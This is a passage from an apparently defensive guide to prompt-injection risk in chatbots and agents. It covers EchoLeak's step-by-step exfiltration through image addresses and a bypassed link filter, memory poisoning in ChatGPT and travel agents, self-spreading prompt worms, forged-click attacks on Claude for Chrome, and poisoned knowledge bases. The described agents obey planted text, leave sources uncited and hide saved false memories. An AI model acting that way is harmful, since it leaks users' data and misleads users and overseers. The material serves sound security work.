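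It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot has an outward channel. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Outsiders cannot query it, and at the time it could not send mail on its own. Researchers at Aim Labs nevertheless found a way to extract data through it, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack and its timeline. In general terms, it worked like this:

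1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the message reads as a request to its human recipient and never mentions AI, so it passes.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the planted instruction. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in the answer. It also leaves the email out of the sources it cites.
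4. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers. The filter does not recognise an alternative way of writing them, so the image address remains.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears. A security policy allows images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft Teams service will fetch any address passed to it. The service requests the image from the attacker's server, and the request carries the data.

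The employee sees an answer and perhaps a broken image. "Zero-click" means they don't have to open the email or click on anything, although they do have to use Copilot. The attacker could make retrieval more likely by dividing a long email into parts on different office topics, as Aim Labs did, so that many different questions would bring up one part or another. In the formula above, this raises n without sending more emails.

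Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the conversation so far and any files Copilot had retrieved for it. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and its entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists its exploitation status as "none".

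That entry gives two severity scores for EchoLeak on the standard scale from 0 to 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Both assumed that the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted harm beyond the flawed component and a limited ability to alter data. The estimated harm from even a single, well-documented flaw therefore depends partly on what the assessor counts as part of the system.

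Willison's list includes several cases before EchoLeak in which prompt injection extracted data from a production system, so Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case is too strong. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or could extract only certain data.

In EchoLeak, the attack path ran from incoming mail to the chatbot's reply. The reply could send data to a stranger because the chat window loaded images, even though many deployers would consider replying the chatbot's most harmless action. A deployer therefore has to check what the surrounding software does with the model's output, as well as which tools the model can call.

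Similar channels have turned up since. A post in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a May 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. The messages could contain external images, and opening a message could leak download links for the user's files.

In another case, from July 2026, the channel for sending data out was the tool that Anthropic's Claude chatbot uses to read web pages, which most people would list only as a source. Anthropic had prevented Claude from visiting addresses that Claude had composed itself, since these could contain private data. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links in order. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed this route.

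### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges. A payment to a fraudster can go ahead without any private data leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the last ingredient. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

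- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers any lasting effect, such as deleting a file or moving money. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously and requires human approval or some other reliable check. Meta modelled the rule on a 2019 guideline for programmers of Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the guideline tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

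Meta's main example is a mail assistant with all three properties, much like the second version of the office assistant. A deployer could remove any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To limit C, it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

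An agent may also change configuration during a session. Meta describes one that starts by browsing the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because whatever the agent read on the web stays in its context.

To test the two rules, a deployer can set them against harms that a taken-over agent might cause:

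| Harm | Does the lethal trifecta cover it? | Does the Rule of Two cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant mails private messages to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| It pays a false invoice | No, because no data has to leave | Only if the payment account counts as a sensitive system |
| It deletes shared files | No, for the same reason | Only if the files count as sensitive |
| A web research agent without private data posts spam or submits false forms | No | No, because it has only A and C |
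| A chatbot gives its user a slanted recommendation | No | No |

Whether the payment and the deletion fall under property B depends on how the deployer reads it. Meta's wording, "sensitive systems or private data", is broad enough to include a payment account. But a deployer who thinks only of confidential documents could decide that an agent with a company card and no access to files has just two of the properties, and let it shop unsupervised.

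The research agent exposes a gap in the rule. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram Meta published with the rule labels each overlap of two properties "Safe" and the overlap of all three "Danger". Willison had welcomed the rule because it included changes of state, but he later added a passage to *New prompt injection papers* objecting to the "Safe" label on A and C, since untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. He also acknowledged that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta is more cautious in its text than in the diagram, claiming only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

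Meta places misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule does not address. That may be fair when an apartment-hunter picks a slightly worse flat, but it is harder to accept for advice on a pension or a large contract. The agent that Wang and colleagues steered into promoting a provider's product could have worked with only A and B, because the simulated users made the final choice. OpenAI accepts a similar limit in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from 2026 that restricts outgoing requests. On the setting's help page, which Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that planted text can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

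Both rules help find designs that need more protection, and do so quickly, but neither can show that a design is safe. The full path count is slower, but it includes the reply as an action and so accounts for slanted answers.

### What changes when nobody has to approve

The Rule of Two allows an agent all three properties if a person approves its actions. In July 2026, the company Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages and act in the user's browser. The flaw gives some idea of how much protection a person's approval provides.

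The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude for Chrome offers nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's claude.ai site. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person, so any other extension with permission to run code on claude.ai could fake a click and start a task.

In the default mode, Claude for Chrome then showed an approval box and waited for the user. Manifold, which found the flaw, rated it 7.7 out of 10 (high) in this mode. If users had switched on "Act without asking", the same task ran with no prompt, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6 (critical). The flaw, the tasks and the attacker were the same in both modes, so the 1.9-point difference comes entirely from the missing confirmation. Both ratings are Manifold's own judgement of severity and don't measure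 losses.

The attack worked only if the user had already installed a malicious extension, and the attacker could then choose only among the nine fixed tasks. Anthropic had imposed that limit in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, to stop other extensions from passing arbitrary requests to Claude. Manifold classes the new flaw as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker cannot write any of the prompt. Hardy's term, "confused deputy", fits better because Claude for Chrome used its own access to the user's mail at the request of an extension that might have had none.

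Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News found the flaw still present in the 7 July version, and there was no patch as of 14 July. According to Hexnode, Anthropic has since renamed both approval modes. A patch would stop forged clicks, but Claude for Chrome would still have the same access to mail, documents and the calendar. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) makes the same distinction between the bugs that vendors fix and the authority an agent carries, which patches don't change.

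An approval box helps only if people refuse dangerous requests. Willison reports a test of this that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers to work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. People who click "approve" all day may have less control over an agent than its settings suggest. If so, the default mode of Claude for Chrome was less safe than a score of 7.7 implies.

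### Attack success by kind of access

An agent's authority determines what an attacker can do after taking it over, and some evidence suggests that it also makes takeovers more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports attack success separately for different kinds of access. In each test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan planted instructions and revised them over up to 200 attempts. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. The safeguards are additional classifiers that look for planted instructions and alert the model.

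| Kind of access | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding environment | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding environment | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

An attack succeeds at 200 attempts if at least one of them achieves the attacker's goal. About a fifth of the goals withstood all 200 attempts on the graphical interface, so the model must have been much weaker on some goals than on others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 20 would almost always be enough. The test may have had only 14 goals, because every figure that Anthropic gives for 200 attempts on the graphical interface is a multiple of one fourteenth.

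These results cannot support VentureBeat's conclusion that the strongest setting is "narrow and constrained" and the weakest "broad and autonomous", because the two tests differed in more than the agent's access.

The most important difference between the two tests is the attacker. Anthropic used a stronger attacker for the graphical interface because the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had already reduced the previous attacker's success rate to zero, although VentureBeat writes of moving the "same attack" from one setting to the other. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0 per cent on the graphical interface. The stronger attacker raised that rate to 78.6 per cent with the same model and kind of access, an increase as large as the whole gap between the coding and graphical tests.

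The graphical test was also easier for the attacker. Anthropic describes a simplified scenario in which the model could always find the planted text, and expects attacks to succeed less often in real use. It is also unclear whether the coding agent had less authority, since an agent that can run commands on a developer's machine may be able to do more damage than one that clicks through menus.

Results from a third setting, web browsing, fit the simple reading poorly. Browsing exposes an agent to text from almost anyone and can involve the user's own accounts. Yet in Anthropic's browser test, only 0.29 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. At least one attempt succeeded in 2.06 per cent of the scenarios. This test used yet another attacker, with ten attempts per scenario, so its results don't disprove the simple reading either.

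To isolate the effect of authority, a tester would have to keep the model, attacker, planted text and task fixed and change only the tools available. Such a test might find no effect on the success rate, but the argument for counting paths would still hold, because extra tools would let an attacker do more with each successful takeover.

### Whether better models can carry more authority

Anthropic's figures also support an argument for giving agents more authority. In the coding test, without safeguards or extended thinking, the attacker achieved 87.5 per cent of its goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5 within 200 attempts, and none against Opus 4.6. If the success rate can fall that far from one model to another, a company could replace its model, let its assistant make payments, and still lower its expected loss. A deployer who considers only authority might keep a vulnerable model with few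 tools when a more resistant one with more tools would be safer.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, automated checks replace most requests for human approval. Anthropic calculated that these checks would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its study, while the developers refused 13.6 per cent. If those figures carry over to ordinary work, giving the agent more independence makes it safer, because developers catch so few of the dangerous commands themselves.

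The argument holds in a particular deployment only if the success rate falls faster than the stakes rise. Suppose a new version of the office assistant raises the average loss per takeover from $500 to $20,000, while the number of attempts stays the same. The success rate then has to fall by more than a factor of 40, say from 2 per cent to below 0.05 per cent. If more authority also attracts more attempts, the success rate has to fall further.

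If none of N independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. A tester would therefore need about 6,000 attacks, all unsuccessful, to support a rate of 0.05 per cent. The outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode recorded no successes in 720 attempts on newer models, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.4 per cent. Those attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they were probably not independent, and the real uncertainty is greater.

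The low rate also has to hold against attackers who adapt. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison summarises an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Attacks on most of these defences had originally been reported to succeed at rates near zero. Attackers who could revise their methods got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

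If a software package's instructions call for the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, Willison does not see how any version of auto mode could recognise that the program steals data, since running such programs is a normal part of the job. He would like to be wrong, but wants more independent confirmation.

Even a model that never obeyed a planted instruction would not protect the rest of the system. Manifold's forged click worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, because the fault was in the extension. The more authority such an extension has, the more damage any fault in it can do.

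Expected loss also does not measure how bad a single failure could be. An assistant with access to payments might fail so rarely that its average yearly loss is lower than the old version's, yet its worst failure could ruin the company. A business with thousands of small, separate deployments can reasonably go by the average, but one that could not survive the worst case has to limit that case directly. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

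## Checking whether a takeover can last or spread

A takeover normally ends with the conversation, when the planted instruction leaves the context. It can last longer if the chatbot can write to something it will read again, such as a list of memories, a configuration file or a knowledge base. Text from a stranger's email can then return weeks later in an unrelated conversation, without the attacker doing anything more. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. If the chatbot's output reaches other chatbots, the instruction can spread to them.

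### How a false memory forms and returns

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a worked example, which TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* and IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describe.

1. A travel assistant opens a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page states that ABC Travel Support is the official provider for emergency bookings. A separate program converts the page to plain text, including the hidden part, and the model saves the claim as a useful fact.
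2. The claim stays in the assistant's memory. If the software stores only the sentence, nothing shows that it came from a web page.
3. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the user asks what to do. The software retrieves the saved claim and adds it to the context.
4. The assistant recommends ABC Travel Support. If it could also make bookings, it might pay the company.

Storage can also give the text more authority. When the assistant first reads the page, the software can tag the text as a tool result, with low authority. But many agents load their memory files into the system prompt, so text saved in those files appears alongside the developer's instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines, keeps its personality, working rules and memories in text files. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it loads them all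 with the same level of trust and does not check them for tampering.

The stored text can be a false statement, such as "ABC Travel Support is the official provider," rather than a command. A filter that looks for instructions may let it through.

### Two demonstrations on ChatGPT

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that an attacker could use ChatGPT's memory to keep stealing a user's conversations. The user only had to open an untrusted website or document in the ChatGPT app for Apple computers. Instructions there made ChatGPT save a memory with a command to leak the conversation through the address of an image, a method EchoLeak later used. The memory applied to every new conversation, so the attacker received them all.

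Rehberger reported in May 2024 that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. He sent the full demonstration in June. OpenAI's fix in September blocked the images, but websites and documents could still write to the memory.

OpenAI later added a rule that a chat using connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, could not also use the memory. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found that a chat could still read the memory first and use a connector afterwards, as described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. Babo's attack began with a shared file that made ChatGPT save two rules. Under the first, whenever the user wrote anything, ChatGPT was to open an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and follow the instructions inside. Under the second, it was to save any sensitive information the user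 shared. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025, after a report in September. A deployer who separates memory from outside material should therefore test both reading before writing and writing before reading.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have also tried to write to the memory of people's assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools marketed as a way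 to "build presence in AI memory".

Better separation of user text from web text would not stop this method, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft counted attempts to alter memories, not how many succeeded. It also found that success varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked.

A promotional memory can also make later attacks easier. Many of the websites had comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments strangers post there.

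### From one email to a changed answer

*AI agent security*, Constantin's (2026) overview for The Next Web, grouped memory poisoning with three other attacks on agents that researchers had published within about ten days in July 2026. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements from that month. In that study, the attacker sends one email and never sees how the agent reacts. An attack counts as successful only if the agent saves a false memory, its visible reply does not reveal this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later session.

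The researchers trained a small model to write the emails by having it practise on a replica of a personal agent. They placed each email in an inbox among harmless messages and tested 56 false memories not used in training. The agent checked the mail either when the user asked or on a schedule while the user was away.

| Model | When the agent checked mail | Saved the false memory | Met all three conditions |
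|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | On request | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On a schedule | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On request | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On a schedule | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | On request | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | On a schedule | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The attack worked less well on request against MiniMax-M2.5 because the model tended to reveal its reasoning to the user, although it had nearly always saved the memory by then. Simple handwritten commands to silently save something never worked against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a deployer who tested with only those commands would have thought both agents were safe.

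The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers started with 200 false memories and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when inserted directly into the store. They also assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter. They did not follow the memories over weeks of use.

*Bad Memory* (2026), also from July, found the writing step much harder. It tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with four models, and outside content seldom got them to overwrite their own memory files. However, text already in those files could successfully attack both current and later sessions. The two studies used different agents and attackers, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that a deployer should focus on what gets into memory, because agents resist it less once it is there.

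A poisoned entry can also stay inactive until the user brings up a sensitive subject such as money. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants such an entry with a single email. Other attacks build up gradually. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences, some of which looked normal for most of the interaction. Checks that examined one step at a time could miss them until the damage appeared.

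### How a planted instruction spreads

An office assistant that reads and sends mail can pass on a planted instruction. To spread, the instruction must include a command to copy the whole text into the assistant's outgoing messages. If a recipient's assistant reads the message and obeys, the cycle repeats. Software that copies itself from system to system is called a worm.

Cohen and colleagues built a laboratory version, Morris II, in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their updated results. The email assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies, so a poisoned message could remain in storage until a suitable request caused an assistant to retrieve it. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised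 a new assistant. When the researchers passed the text along a chain of 20 steps, it continued to copy itself and cause harm nearly 100 per cent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64 per cent of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Whether such a worm would spread widely depends on how many others each compromised assistant compromises:

R = k × v × p

where k is the number of new correspondents it writes to before someone cleans it, v is the share of them with a vulnerable assistant, and p is the chance that a message takes over such an assistant. The outbreak grows if R is above 1. With p at one in five and v at one in ten, k would have to exceed 50. Cleaning an assistant twice as fast would roughly halve k, so the speed of cleaning affects other people's systems as well as the deployer's own.

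Later experiments targeted the files that agents load at the start of each session, rather than mail. In *AgentWorm*, an outsider's message, web page or add-on made an unmodified copy of OpenClaw write the worm into its working rules. The agent then ran the attacker's task at every restart and passed the worm to other agents in shared chat channels. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials with five models, and the worm spread over up to five steps. Chains mostly died out because models paraphrased the text until it stopped working. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, prevented the attack completely.

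Researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL reported longer chains in August 2026, according to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026). They passed four harmful instructions through 20 agents in a row, deleting everything between steps except the file that defines an agent's personality. All four survived, and some changed and became better at spreading. In the wider experiments, attempts to infect the next agent succeeded 55 per cent of the time through the personality file and about 17 per cent of the time through ordinary working files. Agents that started with an empty personality file were the easiest to infect.

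A one-paragraph warning in the system prompt cut the spread to almost nothing, as The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) also reports. The researchers tried more than 150 variants against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. The warning takes so little effort that it is worth adding, but a test on one model does not show that it would stop a stronger attacker on a different model.

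Documents can carry a worm too. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid an instruction in a Word file that made Microsoft's Copilot halve the figures in a financial report and copy the instruction into the new document. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the worm kept spreading after Måløy deleted the original file. He reported it in March 2026. A change to Copilot in April blocked his first wording but not a revised one, and a model upgrade on 14 July stopped the attack for only one day. The worm spreads only when someone uses an infected document as source material. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* notes that merely opening or sharing the file was not shown to trigger it.

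### Whether this has happened outside laboratories

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a planted instruction copying itself among chatbots in ordinary use. Måløy's worm ran on a commercial product, but only in his own demonstration. OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations.

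Two incidents from early 2026 came close. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes a compromised version of the coding tool Cline that installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 machines but did not spread from them. *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* describes a worm that travelled as ordinary code in malicious software packages and planted hidden prompts in developers' coding assistants to steal passwords and keys.

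There is more real-world evidence of lasting takeovers, because the companies in Microsoft's report were trying to influence real customers. Criminal use still seems rare. In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that most demonstrations still came from security researchers.

### Checking the stores

A deployer can begin by listing every store that the chatbot both writes and reads. Each one counts twice in the path count, as an action and as a source. For the office assistant, the list might look like this:

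| Store | How an outsider's text gets in | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The assistant saves a claim from a page or an email | In every conversation, or when relevant |
| Session summaries | The model summarises a conversation that contained planted text | In the next session |
| Its own configuration files | The assistant edits its rules after reading a message | At every start |
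| Knowledge base | The assistant files an answer based on a customer's ticket | When a question matches |
| Shared documents | The assistant drafts from an infected file | When someone reuses the draft |
| Sent mail | The assistant quotes planted text | When it searches the mailbox, or when a recipient's assistant reads the message |

Session summaries are easy to miss because they are saved automatically. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) reports a test by Palo Alto Networks in which planted text entered the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock and carried over into later sessions. If the assistant doesn't need to write to a store, removing its write access closes this route.

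For the remaining stores, each entry should record where its content came from, when the chatbot saved it and whether the user confirmed it. Ordinary software should fill in these fields, since a model following a planted instruction could label a stranger's claim as the user's preference. A summary should also keep the origins of everything that went into it. Otherwise, after one session, a claim from a web page is attributed only to the last conversation with the user.

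Recording where each memory entry came from lets the software treat entries differently. Forcepoint proposes a risk score that rises when an entry seems meant to shape future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar supplier, with extra weight for payment details. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the software holds the new entry until the user decides. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues generated emails that produced normal-looking memory entries, so a score based on wording will miss some. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) combined a policy on what an agent may save with a second screen at retrieval, and greatly reduced one attack's success while keeping the agent useful.

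Expiry limits the damage from entries that get past these checks. If a false memory affects three answers a week, deleting unconfirmed entries after 30 days reduces the number of affected answers in a year from about 156 to 13. The period has to run from the date of the original text. If it restarts whenever the chatbot uses or rewrites an entry, a poisoned entry can last indefinitely.

Users should be able to see and delete what the chatbot has stored about them. Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT both offer this for saved memories, but the deployer should check whether the page listing those memories also shows summaries and configuration files. Deleting a chat isn't enough, because memories saved from it remain until the user deletes them separately, according to OpenAI's explanation quoted in Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo*.

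Cleaning a poisoned store takes more than removing the bad entry, and the order matters:

1. Stop scheduled tasks and block writing, so that the chatbot cannot save the text again during the work. Keep a copy of the store for investigation.
2. Use the origin record to find the email, page or file that the entry came from. Remove or block it, or the chatbot may read it again next week.
3. Search for everything the chatbot wrote after that date, including summaries, drafts and sent messages. Måløy's worm survived the loss of its original file because the copies were enough.
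4. Delete the affected entries, or restore the store from a backup made before the first bad write. Without origin records, nobody may know which backup is old enough.
5. End all open sessions, whose contexts may still hold the text, and start new ones.
6. Review the actions the chatbot took in the meantime, and warn anyone who received an infected message or document.

A deployer can rehearse the cleanup by planting a harmless false fact, such as an invented office closing time, and then trying to find and remove every copy. If the team cannot do this with a sentence it planted itself, it is unlikely to do it with one that an attacker has hidden.

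## Vetting the sources

A planted instruction has to enter the chatbot's context before it can do anything. Vetting means deciding in advance which sources the chatbot may read and having ordinary software block the rest. If the software never fetches an attacker's page, the model cannot obey it, however persuasive the page or weak the model's resistance. This holds even when attackers find new wording, because vetting only requires knowing who can write to a source, whereas a detector has to recognise a planted instruction from its text.

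Who can write to a source is an imperfect guide to whether its text is safe. Most pages written by strangers are harmless, and a file that only colleagues can edit may still be harmful. Vetting therefore excludes a lot of good text along with a little that is dangerous, and it has the least downside when the chatbot doesn't need the excluded text.

### The procedure

The source table has most of what a deployer needs. The order of the steps matters because each step reduces the work in the next.

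1. Decide which sources the task needs. Someone should be able to name a question that the chatbot could not answer without each source. An assistant for expense claims needs the claims and the expenses policy, but probably not the web.
2. Find out who can edit each remaining source, including the people who first wrote any text that others copy into it.
3. Admit sources by allowlist, a list of the only sources the chatbot may use. A list of forbidden sites does much less, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. Entries should be narrow, such as one section of a site. The software that fetches pages has to enforce the list, since a model that is following a planted instruction could ignore it.
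4. Within each admitted source, separate the operator's own pages from the comments and reviews that visitors leave on them.
5. Record the origin of every passage, with its address, author and date, as for saved memories.
6. Recheck a source whenever its content, its owner or its editing rights change.

Users can undo the third step if the chatbot lets them add their own sources. *Data Exfiltration Using Indirect Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2023) describes an early example in Writer, an assistant for drafting documents. Researchers showed that an attacker could prepare a website that made the assistant send out a user's uploaded documents or chat history once the user had added the site as a source. Users who add a website usually know what it is about but not who can edit it.

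### Website chatbots that read everything

Many small businesses run chatbots whose sources nobody has vetted. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plug-ins, ready-made components for adding a chatbot to a website. They searched the plug-in marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and got 116 results. They kept seven and excluded the rest for reasons such as having few users, not using a language model or being unable to draw on a site's own data. They found the other ten, which work on any website, through search engines and blog posts.

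Each plug-in leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. The researchers searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl for these markers and found 10,417 websites that used one of the plug-ins. The April 2025 edition had 17,474. When the researchers visited 200 of these sites, 125 chatbots answered.

Kaya and colleagues installed each plug-in on a test site of their own and ran its scraper to see what site text it collected for the chatbot. In 15 of the 17 plug-ins, the scraper did not distinguish between first-party and third-party text, so it collected customer reviews along with the shop's product descriptions. Many of the plug-ins rerun the scraper on a schedule, so a review posted today can reach the chatbot without anyone at the shop doing anything.

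The researchers then checked whether this happened on real sites, without planting any text. They chose 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plug-in. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 gave details that appeared only in the reviews. So in at least 13 of the 100 shops, customers could already put text into the chatbot's context. The true number is probably higher, because some chatbots declined to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

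The plug-ins also handled the text badly. Seven of the 15 passed it to the model as system messages, with the same authority as the developer's instructions, and only one labelled it as a tool result. Kaya and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated water-bottle shop, using a planted review that contained instructions to search for a rival brand and show the results. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with the least protective system prompt, the attack succeeded in about 40 per cent of runs when the software added the review to the system prompt and in 13 per cent when it passed the review as a tool result. Correct labelling helped a lot, but leaving out the reviews would have stopped the remaining attacks too.

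Conversation history is also a source, and eight of the plug-ins accepted it from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could invent earlier messages, in most cases including ones that appeared to come from the developer. This is a direct attack by the user, so no third party is the victim, but it shows why the source table should include text that seems to be the operator's own. The maker of the most popular plug-in moved the history to its servers within about two months of learning of the flaw.

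A shop can leave out reviews without building a new website. Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster, which groups a page's text by its position in the page's code and uses a model to identify which groups look like visitors' contributions. Reviews nearly always occupy the same part of a page, so the shop can exclude that part. On 30 pages from ten real shops, the tool found the right parts and wrongly flagged only one. It cost about five cents a page, or $100 for a shop with 2,000 pages. Because UGCBuster uses a model that reads strangers' text, a person should check the list of excluded parts before relying on it. The researchers warned the makers of the two most popular plug-ins about scraped reviews, but neither had acted on the warning when the study came out.

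### Knowledge bases

A knowledge base needs stricter vetting than most sources, because many people share it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches the base for the passages most relevant to a user's question and adds them to the context. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single poisoned document affects every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker can get the document in through an ordinary channel, such as a product review, a support ticket or a web page that the base indexes.

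Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to study such attacks systematically. They worked out that a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context. They added five such texts for each target question to a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the chatbot gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. The attacker in this test could not see the collection or query the model. A large volume of material therefore gives little protection to a company that takes its reference material from the open web.

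The 97 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because the chatbot retrieved only a handful of passages per question and the planted ones could fill every place. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) gave the attacker one document per question, alongside genuine passages. He used 921 questions, the same Wikipedia collection and GPT-5-mini, and compared four ways of building the chatbot. He also tried an ordinary false passage, with no tricks to make the search select it or the model believe it, to represent the outdated and mistaken documents that companies already have.

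| Design | False answers with the attack text | False answers with an ordinary false passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Ten copies of the model debate, with one passage each | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| An agent that can search again | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| A system that works through about 2,600 passages in parts | 24.4% | 16.1% |

These figures cover only the questions the system had answered correctly before the attack and for which it received the planted passage. The agent may have done better than the simplest design because it could look for a second source. The last design did best, but Korn cannot tell whether it reasoned better or whether 2,600 genuine passages outweighed one false one. The debating design often failed to give a definite answer even without an attack.

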